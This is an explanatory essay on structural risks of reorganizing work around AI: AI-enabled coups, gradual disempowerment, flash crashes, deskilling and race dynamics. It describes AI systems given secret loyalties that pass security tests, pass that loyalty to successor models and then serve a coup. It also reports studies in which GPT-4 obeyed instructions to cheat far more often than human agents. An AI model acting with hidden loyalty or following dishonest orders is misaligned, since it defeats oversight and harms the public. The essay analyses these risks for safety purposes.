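The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 a project. At that cost and a success rate of 41.3%, AI is worth trying only on projects that would otherwise cost more than about $363, which rules out at least half of the index. At $50 an attempt, the threshold falls to about $121. Neither figure includes the client's time checking the work. Prices are falling, and Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per unit of text than Fable 5.1. But the best models remain expensive, and Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, judge that Fable 5.2 is already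 not worth its price for many tasks.

An insurer that begins a three-year reorganization in 2026 has to decide which tasks to leave to people, but AI may be able to do those tasks before the reorganization is finished. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who expect AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027, would advise against planning around today's limits. Waiting is reasonable if they are right, but if progress slows, the insurer will be behind competitors that learned to work with existing AI while it waited.

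A new insurer with no staff doesn't have to make that choice. It can use AI for whatever AI can do that year, contract out the rest, and hand more work to AI as models improve. If customers move to firms like that, whole occupations could shrink even if no established company ever replaces an employee with an AI system.

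## Risks that come from reorganizing around AI

An insurer with no staff would have nobody to notice wrongly refused claims and report them to a regulator. The older process also guarded against fraud by dividing the work among five employees. The clerk who recorded a claim could not approve it, and the manager who approved it could not send the money, so fraud usually required several people. A test of how accurately an AI system settles claims would not show that this protection was gone, because it came from the division of work and not from anyone's skill.

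Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, calls the risks of reorganizing around AI structural. Most discussion of AI risk concerns systems that malfunction or people who use them to do harm. Structural risks come from incentives, shifts in power and organizations reacting to one another, so they can arise even if every AI system works as intended. They are also harder to measure, and much of the evidence for them comes from history.

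### People who can refuse

In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They needed an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Plotters have always needed many people to take part and many more to stand aside. The report describes three ways in which a very small group, or even one person, could do without them:

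- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state or general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person.
- **Secret loyalty.** The people who build an AI system train it to serve them while it appears to serve its users. Military robots could pass an army's security tests and carry out a coup after the army deployed them. AI systems that help build their successors could pass the loyalty on.
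- **Exclusive access.** A few people at an AI company or in a government control AI far better than anyone else's. It could plan strategy, break into computers and design weapons for them, like a huge staff that never leaks.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think established democracies would be vulnerable too. Nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup, so their argument rests on how past coups failed and on a forecast of what AI will be able to do. The first route also depends on how many people it takes to operate a military's weapons. When it took 180 people to keep one Reaper drone in the air, a plotter needed the cooperation of many of them. A plotter would need far fewer people to use a fleet of autonomous aircraft kept in storage until launch.

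Some experimental evidence suggests that AI refuses dishonest instructions less often than people do. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* describes 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In one task, people instructed an agent that reported die rolls for them, and they earned more for higher reported rolls. When the instructions were to cheat as much as possible, 42% of human agents complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4. In a game about declaring income for tax, the figures were 26% for human agents and 61% for GPT-4. The human agents refused more often even though they could earn a bonus by following instructions.

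People were also less honest when they delegated. About 95% reported their own die rolls honestly, but no more than 16% were honest when they instead set a machine's priority somewhere between accuracy and profit. A manager who used to do the work and now sets goals for AI may therefore feel less responsible for how the AI meets those goals.

The models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, and misreporting a die roll is very different from firing on a crowd. Developers can also train models to refuse. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its model to behave. A passage from it, quoted in the law review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters and says Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. An expert comment from the University of Oxford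 (2026) notes that the constitution never uses the term "human rights", although the 2023 version referred to the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

Copies of one AI model don't decide whether to refuse an order as independently as people can. Anthropic writes that Claude's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices", because so many people send it similar requests. If an illegal order needs the cooperation of 20 officers, and each independently obeys with a probability of 0.9, the chance that all of them obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If 20 copies of one model fill those posts and respond alike, the chance is 90%. A model that reliably refuses such orders would be a better safeguard than the officers, but whoever can change or replace that model can remove the safeguard from all 20 posts at once.

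Real officers do not decide independently, and their refusals often fail. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities jailed him, other commanders led the troops, and the massacre went ahead. So people are a weaker check than the example of 1991 suggests. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentrated power is not enough to establish a catastrophe, and a convincing scenario must also explain why the means of correcting it fail. *AI-Enabled Coups* explains this failure well for soldiers, but less convincingly for courts, legislatures and foreign governments in a country where people still hold most posts.

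Most refusals by officials are small, such as a tax clerk overlooking a late form or a police officer ignoring a minor offense. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that AI agents could end this leniency by detecting and punishing every violation, which would make civil disobedience nearly impossible. Such strict enforcement could also obstruct reform, since people sometimes show that a law is bad by breaking it. Millions of Americans drank through Prohibition, and the difficulty of enforcing it was one reason for its repeal. More consistent enforcement also has benefits, because officials use their discretion to take bribes or favor people like themselves.

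Having a human official approve AI's work does not necessarily provide an effective check on it. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares AI with the secretaries of China's Ming emperors, who drafted replies to official documents for the emperor to approve in red ink. Whoever writes the draft decides which options the ruler considers. An official who signs AI's drafts can still reject them, but writing an alternative takes a lot of work, and the official takes the blame if the draft is wrong. The paper's modern example is a 2023 American lawsuit in which lawyers submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One case is weak evidence of a general pattern, though there is similar evidence from the software company where human reviewers began commenting on far fewer changes.

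### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve human interests partly because they depend on human work. They fear that this support could weaken if AI does the work instead, much as armies closed nearly all their horse hospitals once engines replaced horses. About 60% of American national income goes to labor, and consumer spending is about 70% of output, so firms need people as workers and as customers. Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which helped persuade states to provide schools and extend political rights.

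If AI does the work, each of these dependencies weakens, and attempts to repair one can weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income to replace lost wages. People then rely on the state for income, but the state no longer needs their taxes. This can happen without anyone intending it. Each firm or ministry hands decisions to AI because rivals that do so work faster, and each handover is sensible by itself. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild version, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from an extreme one, in which they cannot afford land, energy or food. They think the result could be permanent.

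Their main historical example is the rentier state, a government that lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and ignore everyone else. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tended to go with less democracy. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil did not make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. The rentier state therefore supports the worry best for countries whose institutions are weak before the money arrives.

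In a detailed criticism, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that if wages disappear, the income goes to the people who own the capital. He thinks the likely result is extreme inequality, with a small group keeping its power, rather than the disempowerment of everyone. Because only a few governments and companies lead in AI, he thinks their leaders should be able to coordinate, particularly if AI gives them truthful warnings. He guesses that extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is about ten times more likely than all people losing power while AI does what its makers intend. He also thinks it could be good to hand decisions to AI that truly serves people's interests.

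Ownership may protect people less than Davidson assumes. Property is only as safe as the state that enforces it, and someone who loses both savings and the ability to earn wages has no means of support. Formal authority can also outlast real power. Britain collects taxes in the name of a king who has no say in how the government spends them, though English kings lost that power through civil war and revolution rather than a quiet drift. Davidson is probably right that a few people would keep control, but most people would have no wages or influence either way.

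Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. People notice what is happening to them and resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm laborers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 to demand limits on AI. A single worldwide decline is also unlikely because countries differ. The European Union has strong labor protections, for example, and China's government controls companies closely.

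These examples support Kulveit and colleagues more than Jedlička allows. The Hollywood strike worked because studios still needed writers, and full automation would remove that leverage. The British government used thousands of soldiers to crush the machine breakers, and an automated police force would make that easier. Jedlička himself expects that fear of advanced AI could set off serious social conflict before the technology arrives.

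### Automated systems that act too fast to stop

The sociologist Charles Perrow called a system tightly coupled if its steps follow one another so quickly that nobody can intervene before a fault spreads. A long chain of AI tasks is tightly coupled because a person checks only the last result. If one firm's chain sends orders or payments directly to another's, even that check may disappear.

Stock trading reorganized around automated programs before most industries did. On 6 May 2010, according to the official US investigation, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the trading volume and made the selling program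 sell faster. In 14 seconds, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss within minutes.

Each program was following its rules. Testing the selling program by itself might have found nothing wrong, because the danger came from its interaction with the others. Investigators disagree about how much this one sale contributed, and American prosecutors later charged a British trader whose fake orders had added to the pressure. It is clearer that the exchange's software ended the fall by pausing trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices began to recover when trading resumed.

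Military automation has killed people in a similar way. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its two crew. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile aimed at the battery's radar. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and that their communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they could not check with anyone who had a wider view. Less than two weeks later, a Patriot shot down an American fighter and killed its pilot. A Pentagon review found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. A person remained in charge of the battery, but the Army had organized the work in a way that left them little chance to disagree with the software.

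In an October 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, discussed larger versions of this problem. He fears a "flash war", in which automated forces on both sides react to each other faster than commanders can intervene. Stock exchanges can halt trading because they have authority over both buyers and sellers, but no one has that authority over two armies. Scharre contrasts these automated reactions with the judgment of the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov. In 1983 a warning system showed five incoming American missiles. Petrov thought a real attack would involve far more, so he did not report the warning as an attack.

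People under pressure also make fatal mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The crew believed the plane was diving toward them, although the ship's computers had correctly recorded it as climbing. A ship facing several fast missiles may have no time for a human decision. So automating a single step can make it safer. It is much more dangerous to connect many fast systems with nothing outside them that can interrupt the whole process.

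### Where future supervisors come from

A firm that stops hiring juniors saves money immediately but may not notice for years that it will run short of senior staff. Suppose an insurer has ten senior assessors who supervise AI, one retires every two years, and a replacement takes eight years to train. If the insurer stops hiring trainees, those already in training fill the gaps for eight years. If it then sees the problem and starts hiring again, the first new senior is ready eight years later, when only six are left.

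The fall in hiring of young workers in occupations exposed to AI could leave too few experts, although nobody yet knows whether it will. Kulveit and colleagues describe a related effect they call anticipatory disinvestment. Firms and students invest less in a skill as soon as they expect AI to take it over, and the resulting shortage gives firms another reason to use AI. A single firm also has little reason to train more people, because competitors can hire them afterward.

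Reorganizing work around a new technology can deprive trainees of practice even if they keep their positions, as robotic surgery shows. In traditional open surgery, a senior surgeon needs a second pair of hands, so trainees do part of the operation. With a surgical robot, one surgeon can control all the instruments from a console. The researcher Matthew Beane reported in 2019 that trainees in robotic surgery mostly watched, and that the few who became skilled often did so by bending the rules to get practice.

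Experienced staff may lose skills too. After four Polish clinics introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopies, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of examinations done without AI, down from 28.4% before. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared periods a few months apart and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

Organizations can preserve training if they pay for it. Autopilots handle most of a normal flight, but regulators still require airline pilots to practice emergencies in simulators. AI could also teach juniors faster than busy seniors do. An insurer that stops training people now is betting that AI will become reliable enough to work unsupervised before its experts retire.

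### Pressure to move too early

Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, asked what the United States would do if its competitors adopted "Terminators" that made bad decisions but made them faster. Scharre quoted Work to explain how armed forces could hand over to machines decisions that their officers want to keep. Firms face similar competitive pressure, which can lead them to act against their better judgment.

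Two insurers are deciding whether to rebuild their claims departments around AI that still makes serious mistakes. The profits they compete for total 100. Whoever moves first takes 80 of that, and moving early brings expected losses of 20 from failures. The table gives one insurer's expected profit:

| | Rival waits | Rival moves now |
|---|---|---|
| **Insurer waits** | 50 | 20 |
| **Insurer moves now** | 60 | 30 |

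Each insurer earns more by moving now, whatever its rival does, so both move and earn 30 each, when both could have earned 50 by waiting. Suppose the law made insurers pay for all the harm to customers, raising the expected losses from 20 to 35. Moving now would then earn an insurer 45 instead of 60 if its rival waited, and 15 instead of 30 if its rival also moved, so both would wait. A government can impose such a rule on firms in its own country, but not on a rival country.

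Fear of a rival can also exceed the actual threat. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but by the autumn of 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful. Scharre notes that software is much harder to count than aircraft or tanks, so a false alarm about an enemy's AI could last longer. Rivals can also be on the same side. The US Army was competing with the Air Force when it rushed into the pentomic division.

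The evidence that rivalry is already forcing armed forces into reckless change is weak. Scharre rejects the term "arms race" for American and Chinese spending, because AI takes up only about 1% of the Pentagon's budget, and says the real competition is over which organization learns to use AI well. This competition does not necessarily reward speed, because a force that reorganizes around unreliable AI may be weaker than one that waits, as long as war does not break out during the wait.

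### Time to adapt and new checks

People who expect AI to spread slowly, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, see the slow pace of reorganization as a protection. Davidson likewise argues that slow disempowerment leaves time to use AI to understand the problem and respond, whereas a coup may succeed before anyone can react. Firms sometimes correct themselves. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive said the emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people for the work again.

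Slow change helps only if someone notices the harm while it is still easy to reverse. Klarna's customers complained quickly, but a shortage of experienced assessors gives no such early warning. Jedlička also stresses lock-in, in which earlier choices become too hard to undo. In 1846 Britain chose the narrower of its two main railway gauges as the standard because it already had about seven times as much track, although the wider one had performed better in trials. Similarly, a ministry that has dismissed its case officers and closed its training school may be stuck with AI it no longer trusts.

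Reorganization can also add checks that the old institution lacked. After the crash of 2010, American regulators introduced automatic pauses in the trading of individual stocks, a safeguard the market did not have when people did all the trading. The pauses have side effects, though. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 of them made it harder for traders to price some funds.

An insurer could do something similar by having one company's AI settle claims and another company's AI re-examine a sample of them, with a permanent record that the regulator can read. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, for much the same reason the old insurer separated approval from payment. Two systems trained on similar data may still make the same mistakes, so a second supplier's AI is a weaker check than it seems. The second AI and the record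 would do little good unless a person had the authority to act on the problems they revealed.

### What an assessor would examine

To judge the danger of a reorganization, an assessor would start with the jobs it eliminated and ask what each holder could block, delay or report, and who can do so now. In the insurer's case, the cashier's only task was to send money, which AI does easily. But the cashier also guarded against fraud by refusing to pay without the manager's signature, and no exposure score includes that safeguard.

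Another risk is that no one can stop an automated process in time. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on only seven of its eight servers, and the eighth began sending unintended orders. Staff, not knowing the cause, removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which spread the fault. The firm lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. Regulators found that it lacked adequate procedures for such an emergency. An assessor would therefore ask who can halt the process without permission from above, and time a drill to see whether they can do it before the damage becomes unbearable.

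Human sign-off also needs testing. If a reviewer approves every draft, the AI's drafts may be excellent, or the reviewer may have stopped reading them. The assessor can test this by slipping in drafts with known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches. The assessor would also count how many cases each reviewer handles, which would raise doubts about the pace the US Army wants from Maven.

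For government offices and armed forces, the assessor would also want to know whose orders the AI systems follow, who can change them, and whether they all come from one supplier. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for whole economies, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount of money it spends without supervision. Few organizations collect such figures yet. It is easier to find out how many people are training for each senior post and compare that with how many seniors are about to retire.
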